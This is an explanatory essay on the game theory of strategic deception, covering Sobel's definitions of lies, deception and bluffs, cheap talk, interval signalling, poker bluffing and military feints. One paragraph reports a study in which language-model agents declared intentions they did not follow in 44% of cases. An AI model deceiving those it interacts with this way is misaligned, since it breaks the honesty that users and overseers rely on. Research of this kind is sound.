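# Whether deception pays when every agent expects to be deceived

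## What counts as deceiving, and as gaining, when lies are expected?

Strategic deception means using words or actions to leave another agent with a worse picture of the facts, in a situation where each side's result depends on what the other does. Economists, philosophers and biologists study it with game theory, the mathematics of such situations. Their examples include sellers who overpraise their goods, generals who stage mock invasions, and predatory fireflies that copy the mating flash of their prey. In many of these contests, every party has a reason to mislead and every party knows it. Buyers then discount a seller's praise, so it is unclear whether the praise earns the seller anything or even deceives anyone. The answer depends largely on what "deceive" and "gain" mean, and researchers use both words in more than one way.

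### Games, beliefs and equilibrium

A game consists of agents, the strategies available to each, and payoffs, which are numbers that represent how much each agent values each possible outcome. When chance is involved, agents compare expected payoffs, which are averages weighted by probability. In a zero-sum game, such as a penalty kick, one side loses whatever the other gains. A sale is usually not zero-sum, since buyer and seller both lose when a good deal falls through.

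In game theory, a mixed strategy is a plan that chooses among actions at random, with fixed probabilities. If a footballer always shot penalties to the left, goalkeepers would learn to dive that way, so good kickers vary their shots. The goalkeeper may know the probabilities exactly and still not know where the next shot will go.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each agent correctly predicts the others' strategies and does the best it can given them. The economist Vincent Crawford (2019) notes in *Deceived while Rational?* that equilibrium combines rational choice by each individual with the "far stronger assumption that players' beliefs are coordinated". Agents in equilibrium therefore know how often each kind of lie occurs and in what circumstances, whereas a car buyer who suspects lies usually knows far less.

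Deception also needs private information, which one agent has and another lacks. In the standard model, a sender observes the state of the world and then sends a message or acts visibly, and a receiver sees this and responds. The receiver starts with a prior probability for each state and revises it by Bayes' rule, which makes the new probability proportional to the prior multiplied by the chance that the sender would send this message in that state.

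Eilat and Neeman (2023), in *Communication with endogenous deception costs*, use a game small enough to follow by hand, and it is easy to picture as a used-car lot. One car in three is sound and the rest are faulty. The seller knows which are which; the buyer does not. The seller earns 1 from any sale and nothing otherwise. The buyer loses 1 by deciding wrongly (buying a faulty car or refusing a sound one), so he buys if he thinks the car at least as likely to be sound as faulty. Suppose that the seller calls every sound car sound, and half of the faulty ones too. Among 300 cars the buyer will hear "sound" about 100 sound cars and 100 faulty ones. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

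probability of sound after "sound" = (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 1/2

That is just enough for him to buy. If he hears "faulty", he can be certain that the car is faulty.

### Lies, deception, damage and bluffs

The economist Joel Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, distinguishes several things that everyday speech conflates. He defines a lie as a message whose accepted meaning the sender believes to be false. It is a lie whether the listener believes it, sees through it or fails to hear it.

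Deception concerns what happens to the receiver's beliefs. A message deceives if it leaves the receiver with beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have. Sobel gives "further from the truth" an exact sense. Write μ(m) for the receiver's beliefs after message m, and μ(n) for the beliefs that would have followed some other message n, one that leaves the true state possible. Message m is deceptive if

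μ(m) = p × μ(n) + (1 − p) × ρ

where p is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ is a set of beliefs that gives the true state no probability at all. The receiver ends up with what n would have taught it, diluted with error.

A message damages the receiver if another available message would have led the receiver to a response that gave it a higher payoff in the actual state. A bluff is a deceptive message or action that the sender would not choose if the receiver knew what the sender knows.

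Sobel's central example has two states, 0 and 1, and two messages, A ("the state is 0") and B ("the state is 1"). The sender always says B in state 1 and sometimes says B in state 0. The car lot has the same structure, with faulty cars as state 0. A seller who calls a faulty car sound is lying. The buyer knows the seller's habits exactly, yet after hearing "sound" he gives only a probability of one half to the car being faulty, whereas hearing "faulty" would have made him certain. In the formula, p is one half and ρ is the belief that the car is sound. So the lie deceives him. It also damages him, because he buys the car and loses 1, when he would have lost nothing if told the truth.

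The buyer has not reasoned badly at any point. He believes that half of the cars the seller calls sound are sound, and he is right. His beliefs are accurate on average across the cars, but the seller's choice of words has made them inaccurate about this one.

The buyer may even be better off with such a seller than with no information. If she lied about only one faulty car in four, a buyer who acted on her word would decide wrongly about one car in six, while a buyer with no information would refuse every car and decide wrongly about one in three. Sobel concludes more generally that a receiver can benefit from a channel that carries some damaging messages, because the alternative is one that carries nothing.

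A steady rate of lying needs a mechanism to sustain it, such as audits. Sobel describes a model by the economist Kristóf Madarász in which a sender gains B from a favourable report and faces a larger penalty P if the receiver checks the report and finds it false. When the chance of a check is B/P, a sender with bad news does equally well by lying or being honest, so it can settle on lying a fixed share of the time.

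The four concepts do not always coincide in practice. Recommendation letters that overstate every candidate's ability contain lies, but they do not deceive readers who discount them correctly and so form accurate beliefs. Lies also deceive nobody when receivers ignore them, as in what game theorists call babbling, where messages carry no information and receivers pay no attention to them.

A true statement can deceive when the receiver expects a lie. Crawford gives an example from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. The defeated general Cao Cao can flee by the easy Main Road or the dreadful Huarong Road. His pursuer Kongming waits in ambush on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there, in effect announcing where he is. Cao Cao expects a trick, concludes that the enemy must be elsewhere, and rides into the ambush. In *Deception through telling the truth?!*, the economist Matthias Sutter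 (2007) used a laboratory game to argue that a truthful message should count as deception when the sender expects the receiver not to follow it. Sobel's definition also counts such a message as deception, because it depends on how the sender expects the receiver to interpret the message, regardless of whether the message is literally true.

Deception can also occur without damage, as when a doctor withholds painful details that could change nothing. The car seller's lie deceives and damages the buyer, but it is not a bluff on Sobel's definition, because her words don't directly affect her payoff. If the buyer already knew the car's condition, the seller would do equally well whatever she said. A large poker bet on a bad hand is a bluff but not a lie, because a bet has no accepted meaning that could be false.

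These distinctions affect what an experiment measures. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared the declared intentions of language-model agents with their next moves and found that 44% of declarations were dishonest even where the agents had no permission to lie. That figure measures how often declarations and moves differed, but not whether any other agent believed the declarations. The effect of a penalty also depends on what it targets. In the model of *Truth and Deception* (2026), a higher penalty for deceiving makes the sender more informative, but the receiver's beliefs then respond more strongly to messages, which increases the sender's incentive to slant them.

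### Is an expected deception still a deception?

A corporate executive in the book *Moral Mazes* asked, "if everyone knows that we're lying, is a lie really a lie?" It is under the definition above, because lying does not depend on the audience. Specialists disagree about whether such a lie deceives.

In *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) hold that a lie does not deceive a receiver who fully expects it. They take deception to mean inducing false beliefs through communication and exploiting them. They call such beliefs "clearly incompatible with traditional equilibrium analysis", since a receiver in equilibrium has already allowed for the sender's habits. In their view, a poker bluff exploits an opponent's imprecise belief, not an incorrect one. Ottaviani and Squintani had written in 2006 that "deception is impossible" among fully strategic players.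 To make deception possible, the 2007 paper adds credulous investors, who take recommendations literally, to its model of stock analysts and investors.

Eilat and Neeman reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They measure deception against what the equilibrium leads the receiver to expect. By their standard, a seller who calls half of her faulty cars sound does not deceive a buyer who expects this, though she would if she departed from her usual practice. They argue that a receiver who does not believe the sender cannot be deceived. That is true, and Sobel agrees, but it resolves the question only for babbling. The car buyer partly believes the seller, and he buys the faulty car because of that belief.

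Sobel replies that Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani call a belief false only if it conflicts with the receiver's prior information and the sender's equilibrium strategy. By that test, nobody who applies Bayes' rule correctly can be deceived in equilibrium. Sobel instead compares beliefs with what the sender, knowing the actual state, could have brought about. Both sides accept the numbers in the car example but disagree over whether to judge the buyer's beliefs across all the cars or for the car in front of him. Judging car by car is more useful for finding out whether deception pays, because the other standard settles that question by definition, even when the seller sells a hundred faulty cars.

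The philosophers Don Fallis and Peter Lewis argue in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* that a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's beliefs less accurate than before. They support this with a shell game in which a ball lies under one of three cups. You turn over the third cup and find nothing, so your probability for each of the other two rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Your probability for the wrong cup has therefore risen too, but you have learned something and nobody has misled you.

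The proposal has an awkward consequence, which Zack Davis brought to a wider audience in his essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*. A firefly enters a patch of forest that holds a potential mate with probability 1/3, a predator of another species with probability 1/6, and otherwise nothing. At first only mates flash, so a flash means a mate. Then predators evolve the same flash, and the first fireflies to meet it wrongly conclude that there is no predator and die. After enough generations, the prey adjust to the fact that a flash now means a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3. When a predator flashes, the prey's estimate of the probability of a predator then rises from 1/6 to 1/3, which is closer to the truth. Fallis and Lewis accept that the signal, although it seems deceptive, is "not actually misleading or deceptive".

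Fallis and Lewis's position is narrower than this passage alone suggests. They think deception can survive being expected, and they construct equilibria in which it does. The car lot case also passes their test for deception, because the lie lowers the probability that the buyer gives to a faulty car being faulty, from 2/3 to 1/2. The firefly case fails the test because the flash also truthfully rules out an empty patch, which raises the probability of every remaining possibility.

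Readers of Davis's essay found two weak points in the prior-belief yardstick. One reader imagined a population in which 98% of people always tell the truth, half of them good and half evil, while the remaining 2% are evil and lie. A stranger who is an evil liar says that he is good. His claim raises the listener's probability that he is an evil liar from 2% to about 4%, but lowers the probability that he is evil at all from 51% to about 4%. Whether the claim counts as deceptive therefore depends on how finely one divides the states of the world.

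Another reader described a seeker whose object is equally likely to lie north, east, south or west. Everyone knows that two thirds of witnesses want to help him and a third want to hinder him. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The seeker's probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, so a measure based only on the true state, such as Davis's, records an improvement. But his probability for south rises to 2/3, and he walks directly away from the object. Fallis and Lewis leave open which measure of inaccuracy is right, and the choice matters here because adding up squared errors over all four directions makes his beliefs worse than before. Sobel's definition counts the statement as deceptive, because if the witness had said "north", the seeker would have given north 2/3 and south 1/3, and his actual beliefs are a mixture of those beliefs and error.

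Sobel's own objections to the prior as a benchmark are that it can classify a message as deceptive when the message has no effect on beliefs, and that outside equilibrium it can leave a sender with no way to avoid deceiving. His definition has drawbacks too. It counts telling part of the truth as deception whenever the sender could credibly have told all of it, whereas many philosophers would call that keeping someone in the dark. And it counts the predatory firefly's flash as deceptive only if the predator had some other signal that the prey would have read as a clearer sign of danger.

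In a later paper, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis offer a new account of what a signal means, under which the mimic does mislead and deceive. Davis favours a related idea, that a signal gets its meaning from interactions in which sender and receiver want the same thing. Mates and their suitors share an interest in finding each other, so the flash means "mate", and the predator exploits that meaning. Sobel presented a family of definitions in a talk at UC Irvine, *On the Relationship Between Damage and Deception*. Each definition comes with a class of preferences for which behaviour is deceptive if and only if it harms the receiver. This approach seems sensible, because whether a belief counts as worse depends on what the receiver intends to do with it.

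### Three measures of gain

Suppose that a message does deceive. Saying that it pays requires a comparison, and three comparisons are common.

The gain over lone honesty is what an agent earns by deceiving, minus what it would earn by being honest while the others behaved as before. A single agent needs this figure to decide what to do next. The gain over shared honesty is what an agent earns when all deceive, minus what it would earn if all were honest and believed. This figure matters to anyone who could change the behaviour of a whole group, such as a regulator. The gain over silence is what an agent earns with deceptive messages, minus what it would earn if no one could send messages. This comparison removes the channel for everyone because an agent who stays quiet while others talk reveals information by its silence.

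On the car lot, if the seller is honest and the buyer believes her, she sells one car in three and earns 1/3 on average. If nobody can speak, the buyer refuses every car and the seller earns nothing. The table compares these baselines with three ways of lying and adds a game from Fallis and Lewis.

| Situation | Sender earns | Gain over lone honesty | Gain over shared honesty | Gain over silence |
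|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller calls every car sound; buyer believes her | 1 | +2/3 | +2/3 | +1 |
| Seller calls every car sound; buyer ignores her | 0 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Seller calls half the faulty cars sound; buyer knows the rate | 2/3 | +1/3 | +1/3 | +2/3 |
| Fallis and Lewis's mating game | 8.25 | +2.25 | +2.25 | −3.75 |

Eilat and Neeman show that a seller who can lie without penalty or qualms ends up with nothing. She would call every car sound, and the buyer, expecting this, would ignore what she says. She loses 1/3 compared with a world where all sellers are honest. She can't recover that loss by becoming honest on her own, because the buyer would still ignore her, so she gains exactly zero from lying compared with being the only honest seller.

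The seller who lies about half of the faulty cars does better than an honest one on every measure, even though the buyer knows how often she lies. This holds only if something binds her to that rate. Eilat and Neeman suppose that she faces a large penalty for departing from it; without one, she would be tempted to call the remaining faulty cars sound as well. The whole benefit of communication goes to her, because the buyer still makes the wrong choice on one car in three, as he would if she never spoke.

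In Fallis and Lewis's mating game, whether females gain from deception depends on whether it is compared with honesty or with silence. Females of a species are equally likely to be terrestrial or amphibious, and they signal their type to males, who choose where to mate. A terrestrial female gets a payoff of 12 on dry land or on the beach. An amphibious female gets 12 on the beach, 4 on dry land and nothing in the water. If every female reports her type truthfully, males take the terrestrial ones to dry land and the amphibious ones to the water, and females average 6. If some amphibious females signal that they are terrestrial, the average rises to 8.25 in one such arrangement. But a male who receives no information goes to the beach, where every female gets 12.

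Deception's gain over lone honesty can also differ from its gain over shared honesty. A referee who alone stopped inflating her letters would hurt her candidates, because readers would still discount what she wrote, but if every referee stopped, candidates as a group might be no worse off. Sobel considers a large class of games in which messages don't directly affect payoffs and the sender always wants a somewhat higher response than the receiver does. He reports that, under a standard technical condition, the sender's expected payoff is higher with a fully informed receiver than in any equilibrium. In those games the gain over shared honesty is always negative, even though no sender in equilibrium can do better by changing its own message.

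## Can talk alone mislead an opponent who expects lies?

Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it doesn't itself affect the sender's payoff, it doesn't commit the sender to anything, and the receiver can't check it. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) describe colleagues who ask why anyone would tell the truth under these conditions. They answer that messages still change payoffs if listeners act on them, and that a misinformed listener often makes a choice that is bad for the speaker too. This reason for honesty disappears in a zero-sum game, where both sides know that the sender gains whatever the receiver loses by making a mistake.

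### Free talk in a zero-sum game

Crawford uses the Allied landings of 1944 as an example. The Allies can land at Calais or in Normandy, and the Germans can concentrate their defence at either. Before landing, the Allies assemble a dummy army in the Thames Estuary, which amounts to announcing a landing at Calais. Suppose an undefended Calais is worth 2 to the Allies, an undefended Normandy 1 and a defended beach nothing, and the Germans lose whatever the Allies gain.

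Without the dummy army, the Germans can limit the Allies to an expected payoff of 2/3 by defending Calais with probability 2/3. The Allies then expect 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 from landing there and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 from landing in Normandy. If the Allies choose Calais with probability 1/3, they expect 2/3 wherever the Germans are, so the Germans cannot hold them to less. Game theorists call this figure the value of the game, and every finite two-player zero-sum game has one.

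1. The Germans can ignore it. They defend Calais with probability 2/3 whatever they see in the estuary, and the Allies then get 2/3 wherever they land. An equilibrium cannot give the Allies more than that, because the Germans would do better by switching to this plan.
2. The Allies can make it meaningless. They build the dummy army in every case and choose the beach by the same lottery as before. Whatever the Germans read into the army, the Allies get 2/3, so an equilibrium cannot give them less.
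3. The Allies therefore earn exactly 2/3, as they would if they could send no signal at all.

The same steps apply for any value v. They also apply when the sender has private information, in which case the sender gives the same message in every state and otherwise plays as it would without talking.

If both sides talk, even for many rounds, each can combine the two plans by saying things unconnected with what it knows or intends, ignoring everything it hears, and then playing its silent strategy. Against such an opponent, even a long conversation can only lead a player to a strategy it could have chosen in the silent game. Each side can therefore secure the payoff it would get without talk, and in a zero-sum game neither can get more unless the other gets less. The proof needs exactly two sides, because among three players whose payoffs sum to zero, two may be able to use private talk to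 coordinate against the third.

The gain over silence is thus zero. The gain over lone honesty is also zero when the Germans ignore the estuary, since they would ignore an honest signal too. The gain over shared honesty is 2/3, because if the Allies revealed their true destination and the Germans believed them, the beach would be defended. All of that gain comes from keeping the destination secret, which the Allies could do equally well by sending no signal. The dummy army is a lie when the Allies land in Normandy, but it deceives nobody because the Germans ignore it.

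In the real war, the Germans did over-defend Calais. Crawford sees such cases as a puzzle for equilibrium theory. One solution is that there are limits to how far people reason.

### Opponents with a little in common

The result depends on the two sides' interests being exactly opposed. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course notes, points out that it can fail when the sides rank the outcomes in opposite order but their gains and losses differ in size. In an invented example, raiders will come from the left or the right, by day or by night, with all four combinations equally likely, and only they know which. The defender can post his guards on the left, on the right, or half on each side. Guards on the correct side give the defender 4 and the raiders 0, while guards on the wrong side give the defender 0 and the raiders 4. If he splits them, each party gets 3 by day, when they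 see each other and hold back, and 1 by night, when they blunder into a fight. In all four cases, the two sides rank the outcomes in opposite order.

Without talk, every posting gives each party 2 on average. But the raiders can safely reveal the hour. If they say "day", the defender splits his guards and each party gets 3. If they say "night", he picks a side at random and each gets 2 on average. Lying about the hour would cut the raiders' payoff from 3 to 2 by day and from 2 to 1 by night. Revealing the hour truthfully raises each party's average to 2.5, while the raiders still reveal nothing about the side.

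Outside zero-sum games, talk fails if the sender would rank the receiver's responses in the same order whatever the sender knew (Sobel, *Signaling Games*, 2007). Job applicants of every ability want the higher wage, so an employer learns nothing from a claim of high ability. A buyer likewise learns nothing from the claims of a used-car seller who faces no penalty for lying. Sobel's condition excludes senders who are indifferent between messages, however, and Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) showed that talk can be valuable in those cases.

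The main example in *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (Steg, Garashli and colleagues, 2024) can be pictured as a broker advising a client. The client can keep his cash, buy bonds or buy shares, and the broker earns 0, 1 or 2 respectively. Bonds and shares are equally likely to be the right purchase, and only the broker knows which is right. The client gets 3 from cash, 4 from the right purchase and 0 from the wrong one, so he buys only if he is at least 3/4 sure of the right purchase. Without advice he keeps his cash and the broker earns nothing.

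Suppose that the broker always says "shares" when shares are right, and also says it one time in three when bonds are right. On hearing "bonds", the client is certain and buys them. On hearing "shares", he gives shares a probability of

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 3/4

which leaves him indifferent, and he buys them half the time. The broker then expects 2 × 1/2 = 1 from saying "shares" and gets 1 from saying "bonds", so he is content to go on lying at this rate. If the client trusted him more, he would say "shares" every time and the word would lose its meaning.

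Here free talk does mislead a client who expects it to. When bonds are right and the broker says "shares", the client's beliefs end up less accurate than if the broker had said "bonds". The broker gains 1 over silence but nothing over lone honesty, which would earn him the same. He loses 1/2 against shared honesty, because an honest broker whom clients believed would average 1.5. The client averages 10/3, which is better than the 3 he gets from cash. Wolitzky adds that if the broker had some means beyond talk of binding himself to this rate of lying, he would earn 5/3, more than honesty would bring, because the client would then buy shares every time he heard the word.

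It is doubtful how well such equilibria describe real advisers, because they require the broker to be exactly indifferent. Steg and colleagues asked what happens if his payoffs depend very slightly on the state. The equilibrium holds if he likes selling shares a little more when shares are right. If he likes it a little less, he switches to saying "bonds" in that state and the equilibrium breaks down. They prove that in all two-state games of this kind, the sender's best payoff survives some ranges of small changes, but no gain from talk survives all of them. They also cite Diehl and Kuzmics, who studied a related class of games and found that no informative equilibrium survives slight uncertainty about the sender's preferences.

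### Vague talk between partial allies

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a milder and probably more common conflict. Both sides want a higher response when the state is higher, but the sender always wants a somewhat higher response than the receiver does. Farrell and Rabin illustrate this with Sally, a job applicant who knows her own ability. The firm bases her pay and workload on how able it thinks she is. She wants it to think she is a little more able than she is, but not so able that it gives her a job she can't handle.

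Precise claims cannot be credible here. If the firm believed Sally's figure, she would add her preferred exaggeration b to the truth. If the firm subtracted some amount c from every claim, she would add b + c. Broad categories can be credible, because she can then exaggerate only by jumping to the next category, which may be further than she wants to go.

In the standard example, Sally's ability θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The firm chooses a response a and loses (a − θ)², so it wants a to match her ability. Sally loses (a − θ − b)², so she wants a to exceed her ability by b. Crawford and Sobel prove that in every equilibrium the sender divides the range into intervals and reveals only which one contains the true value, with babbling being the case where there is only one interval.

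The firm responds to each message with the midpoint of the interval. If Sally's ability falls exactly on a cut-off, she must be indifferent between the messages on either side of it, so the response she would like best must lie halfway between the two midpoints. Calling three successive cut-offs x, y and z, this means

y + b = (1/2) × [(x + y)/2 + (y + z)/2]

which simplifies to z = 2y − x + 4b. Each interval is therefore longer than the one below it by 4b, and talk becomes vaguer towards the top, where the temptation to exaggerate leads. If the lowest of N intervals has length L, the lengths add up to

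N × L + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

L must be positive, so N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. For two intervals, b must be below 1/4. At 1/4 or above, only babbling is possible, even though the two sides still agree that abler people should get higher responses.

When b = 1/20, three intervals are allowed because they give 2 × 3 × 2/20 = 0.6, but four are not because they give 1.2. With three intervals, L is 2/15, the cut-offs are 2/15 and 7/15, and the firm responds with 1/15, 3/10 or 11/15. The table gives the average losses for each possible outcome, with honest and believed talk for comparison.

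| Outcome when b = 1/20 | Firm's average loss | Sally's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, precise and believed | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Three intervals | 0.0159 | 0.0184 |
| Two intervals (cut-off at 2/5) | 0.0233 | 0.0258 |
| Babbling | 0.0833 | 0.0858 |

Wolitzky shows that Sally's loss is always the firm's loss plus b². The firm's average response equals her average ability in every equilibrium, so wanting a higher response doesn't raise it on average. It only creates vagueness, from which both she and the firm lose. She does 0.0674 better than under silence and 0.0159 worse than under shared honesty.

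### Messages that harm a receiver who wants to hear them

Some messages in these equilibria harm the receiver, as the car seller's lies harm the buyer. Suppose Sally's ability is 0.48. She truthfully reports that it is above 7/15, and the firm responds with about 0.73. If she had claimed the middle interval, the firm would have responded with 0.30, which is closer to her real ability. The same thing happens whenever her ability is no more than 1/20 above a cut-off, which is one time in ten.

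The firm can predict how often this will happen, but not when. Sobel points out that the firm can avoid it only if it stops listening, which in this example would make its average loss about five times as large.

This harm need not involve deception in Sobel's sense. Sally's statement is true, and no other message would have left the firm with beliefs closer to the truth. The lie about the middle interval would have led the firm to a better choice, even though it would also have made the firm rule out her real ability. Whether Sally's messages are lies depends on the vocabulary used. Sobel shows that one can relabel the messages of any informative equilibrium so that the sender lies, while the receiver, who knows the code, responds exactly as before.

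### Will agents find the informative equilibrium?

Babbling, in which the sender's messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them, is an equilibrium even when both sides want the same thing, because neither side gains by changing its behavior alone. Farrell and Rabin call this outcome "absurd" between people who share a language and have no reason to lie. Wolitzky describes a test, due to Chen, Kartik and Sobel, for cases of partial conflict. A sender who wants to seem better than she is has no motive to claim the lowest possible ability, so the receiver should believe her if she does. An equilibrium is therefore suspect if a sender with the lowest ability would rather admit it than follow her equilibrium strategy.

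When b is 1/20, a Sally with ability 0 would like a response of 1/20, and confessing gets her 0. Babbling gets her 1/2 and the two-interval equilibrium gets her 1/5. Both are further from 1/20 than 0 is, so she would confess. The three-interval equilibrium gets her 1/15, which she prefers to 0, so it is the only one that passes the test. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They assume that higher states never lead to lower messages and that higher messages never lead to lower responses. Under a standard condition, if the sender and receiver repeatedly adopt the best reply to each other's strategy, they converge on a single informative equilibrium.

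These arguments rely on the simple structure of the Crawford and Sobel model. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves that in games with many unrelated states and actions, it is NP-hard to decide whether any equilibrium gives the receiver a higher payoff than babbling. No known method solves every large case of this problem quickly. Suspicious agents may therefore ignore each other even when useful talk is possible, because a babbling equilibrium is much easier to find.

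### Assumptions behind the results

All these equilibria assume that agents predict each other correctly. In the landing game, the Germans can protect themselves without predicting the Allies, because ignoring the signal guarantees the payoff they would get with no signal. But if they act on a wrong prediction of the Allies' behavior, they can get less, and the Allies gain the difference. Agents who reason only a few steps ahead, or who keep learning without settling on a strategy, can make this mistake.

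The models also end once the receiver responds, so they leave out repeated meetings. Repetition alone does not make talk useful between enemies. If every meeting is zero-sum and both sides give the same weight to the future, the whole series is also zero-sum and the same proof applies. Where the two sides share some interests, a sender caught lying may not be believed at the next meeting, so it can benefit from building a record of honesty and later using that record to make a lie believable.

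The remaining assumption is that any sender can say anything without losing by it. Sobel explains in his survey that if senders can prove their claims, they may end up revealing what they know. The sender with the highest quality proves it, the next highest then has reason to do the same, and so on. It also matters whether sending a signal is harmful to the sender. The Allies could make their signal meaningless only because they lost nothing by sending it in every case, but a poker player who bets heavily on every hand loses money whenever an opponent with better cards calls.

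## Why does bluffing pay against an opponent who knows how often it happens?

In a zero-sum game, a player can make an opponent's mere talk worthless by ignoring it, but a poker player who ignores bets loses money. If he folds to every bet, his opponent can take every pot by betting on every hand, and if he calls every bet, she can bet only when she holds the better cards. He has to treat each bet as evidence about her hand, which gives her a reason to make her bets misleading.

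### One betting game in full

A bettor and a caller play for a pot of 1. The bettor's hand is equally likely to be a sure winner or a sure loser, and only she knows which. She can check or bet 1. If she checks, they compare hands and the better one wins the pot. If she bets, the caller can fold, which gives her the pot, or call by putting in 1 himself, and then the better hand wins everything. When he calls, she gains 2 with a winning hand (the pot and his 1) and loses 1 with a losing hand.

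Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, call this kind of game Basic Endgame and find close matches for it in the last betting round of real stud poker. In their example, the bettor shows a five, six, seven and eight and has one card face down, while the caller shows a pair of kings. The bettor wins only if her hidden card is a four or a nine.

She has no reason to check a winning hand, so she bets all of those. A bet on a losing hand is a bluff, since she wouldn't make it if he could see her cards. Suppose that she bluffs with a share s of her losing hands. A bet is then a bluff with probability s/(1 + s). By calling, he wins 2 if she is bluffing and loses 1 if she isn't, so he breaks even when

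2 × s/(1 + s) = 1 × 1/(1 + s)

which gives s = 1/2. If she bluffs less than this, he does best to fold every time, and if she bluffs more, he does best to call every time.

His calling rate follows from the same reasoning. A bluff wins 1 if he folds and loses 1 if he calls, so it breaks even when he calls half the time. At these rates, her winning hands earn 1 half the time and 2 the other half, for an average of 1.5. Her losing hands average 0, so she averages 0.75 overall. The table shows her average for other combinations of rates.

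| Bettor's plan | Caller always folds | Caller calls half the time | Caller always calls | Caller makes his best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Bluffs with half her losing hands | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Always bluffs | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If she bluffs with half her losing hands, she averages 0.75 whatever he does. She could announce this plan beforehand without lowering that average, as long as he couldn't tell which hands were bluffs.

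Bluffs earn the bettor nothing on average, but they pay because they make her opponent call when she has a winning hand. If she never bluffed, he would fold to all her bets, and a winning hand would earn her only the pot. When she bluffs, he either folds and gives up a pot he would have won, or calls and wins 2, so he averages 1, the same as if she had checked. When she has a winning hand, he loses 0.5 on average by calling bets he would fold to if she never bluffed.

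Each bluff still deceives him in Sobel's sense. After she bets, he thinks there is a 1/3 chance that she has a losing hand, whereas if she had checked, he would have known that she had one.

She would still average 0.75 if she stopped bluffing while he went on calling half the time, so bluffing gains her nothing over being honest on her own. It gains her 0.25 over betting honestly and being believed, which would average 0.5. She would also average 0.5 if the rules allowed no betting, and talk without betting would not have raised that average.

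### When the players change seats

The bettor has an advantage over the caller, but poker players take turns in the two roles. If each player puts 0.5 into the pot before every hand and both play optimally, the bettor nets 0.25 and the caller loses 0.25, so each nets zero over two hands, one in each role. Two players who never bluffed, and knew this about each other, would also net zero, so they gain nothing by both bluffing.

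But neither player can safely stop bluffing while the other continues. If a player never bluffs and her opponent knows it, she takes only 0.5 as the bettor, which nets her nothing. She still loses 0.25 as the caller, so on average she loses 0.125 a hand.

This loss appears only once the opponent adjusts. If he keeps calling half the time, a player who never bluffs does as well as one who bluffs. In *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*, Ferguson and Ferguson define a mistake as a strategy that some optimal strategy of the opponent beats by more than the value of the game. By that definition, never bluffing isn't a mistake in this game, because the caller's only optimal strategy earns him the same amount however often she bluffs.

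An attentive opponent would soon notice if she never bluffed. If she bluffed at the best rate, a third of the bets he called would be bluffs, so the chance of calling ten bets and finding a winning hand each time would be (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2%. But adjusting by folding to every bet is risky, because she can then bluff with every losing hand and take the whole pot each time until he notices. If he keeps calling half the time, he avoids that risk but gives up the profit he could make from her honesty.

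### Stronger hands, larger bets and further rounds

The best rates depend on how likely the bettor is to hold a winning hand. *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* gives the rule for a pot of K, a bet of 1 and a probability P of a winning hand: bluff with a share of losing hands equal to

1/(1 + K) × P/(1 − P)

and call with probability K/(1 + K). When the pot is 1 and only a quarter of hands are winners, the bettor should bluff with one losing hand in six. The caller should still call half the time, because his rate doesn't depend on P.

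When winning hands are common enough, bluffs make a profit instead of just breaking even. With a pot and bet of 1, the rule reaches a bluffing rate of 100% at P = 2/3. Above that, the caller loses by calling even if he knows that she bets on every hand. If three quarters of her hands are winners, she should always bet and he should always fold, which earns her 1. Betting honestly would earn her 0.75, whether or not he believed she was honest, so she gains 0.25 on all three measures.

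Larger bets also help her. If she can bet 3 into a pot of 1 in the original game, with equal chances of a winning and a losing hand, she should bluff with three quarters of her losing hands. He should call a quarter of the time, and her average rises from 0.75 to 0.875. Ferguson and Ferguson report an unpublished result by Cutler that a bettor in this game may as well always bet the maximum. They warn against varying the bet size with the strength of the hand, because the caller can exploit the pattern.

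A second round of betting helps her even more. Suppose that after he calls her bet of 1 she can bet again, this time 3, the size of the new pot. The second round is the original game with every amount tripled, so she can secure three quarters of the pot of 3. That leaves him 0.75, but calling the first bet costs him 1. He therefore does best to fold to the first bet, and she takes the pot with every hand, good or bad, without ever having to make the second bet.

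These games are unusual in that the caller has no private information. The mathematician John von Neumann studied a model in which both players hold hidden hands. Each hand is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and the higher number wins. Each player pays 1 into the pot, and the first player may then bet 2. Her best plan is to bet with the top two ninths of her hands, bluff with the bottom ninth, and check the rest, so a third of her bets are again bluffs. The second player should call with the top four ninths of his hands.

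She bluffs with her worst hands because any hand she bluffs with will probably lose if he calls. A middling hand has a fair chance of winning if she checks, so bluffing would waste it. Here, bluffing with any but her worst hands is a mistake in the technical sense. Betting the maximum is no longer best either. If the players must fix the size of the bet before they see their hands, her best bet equals the pot.

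### Feints and audits

Generals and companies bluff with resources in much the same way. In 1879, oil producers building a pipeline to escape Standard Oil's control had surveyors map false routes so that the company couldn't block the real one. Hendricks and McAfee (2006), in *Feints*, use this case and the Allied deception over Calais to introduce a model of such manoeuvres. They count what the Allies spent on the deception, including two bombs dropped on Calais for every one on Normandy, whereas Crawford's version of the Calais story treats the dummy army as free.

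In one model, an attacker divides a fixed force between two fronts, and only he knows which matters more. The defender sees a signal that indicates one of the fronts. The more force the attacker sends to a front, the more likely the signal is to indicate it. The defender then divides his own force.

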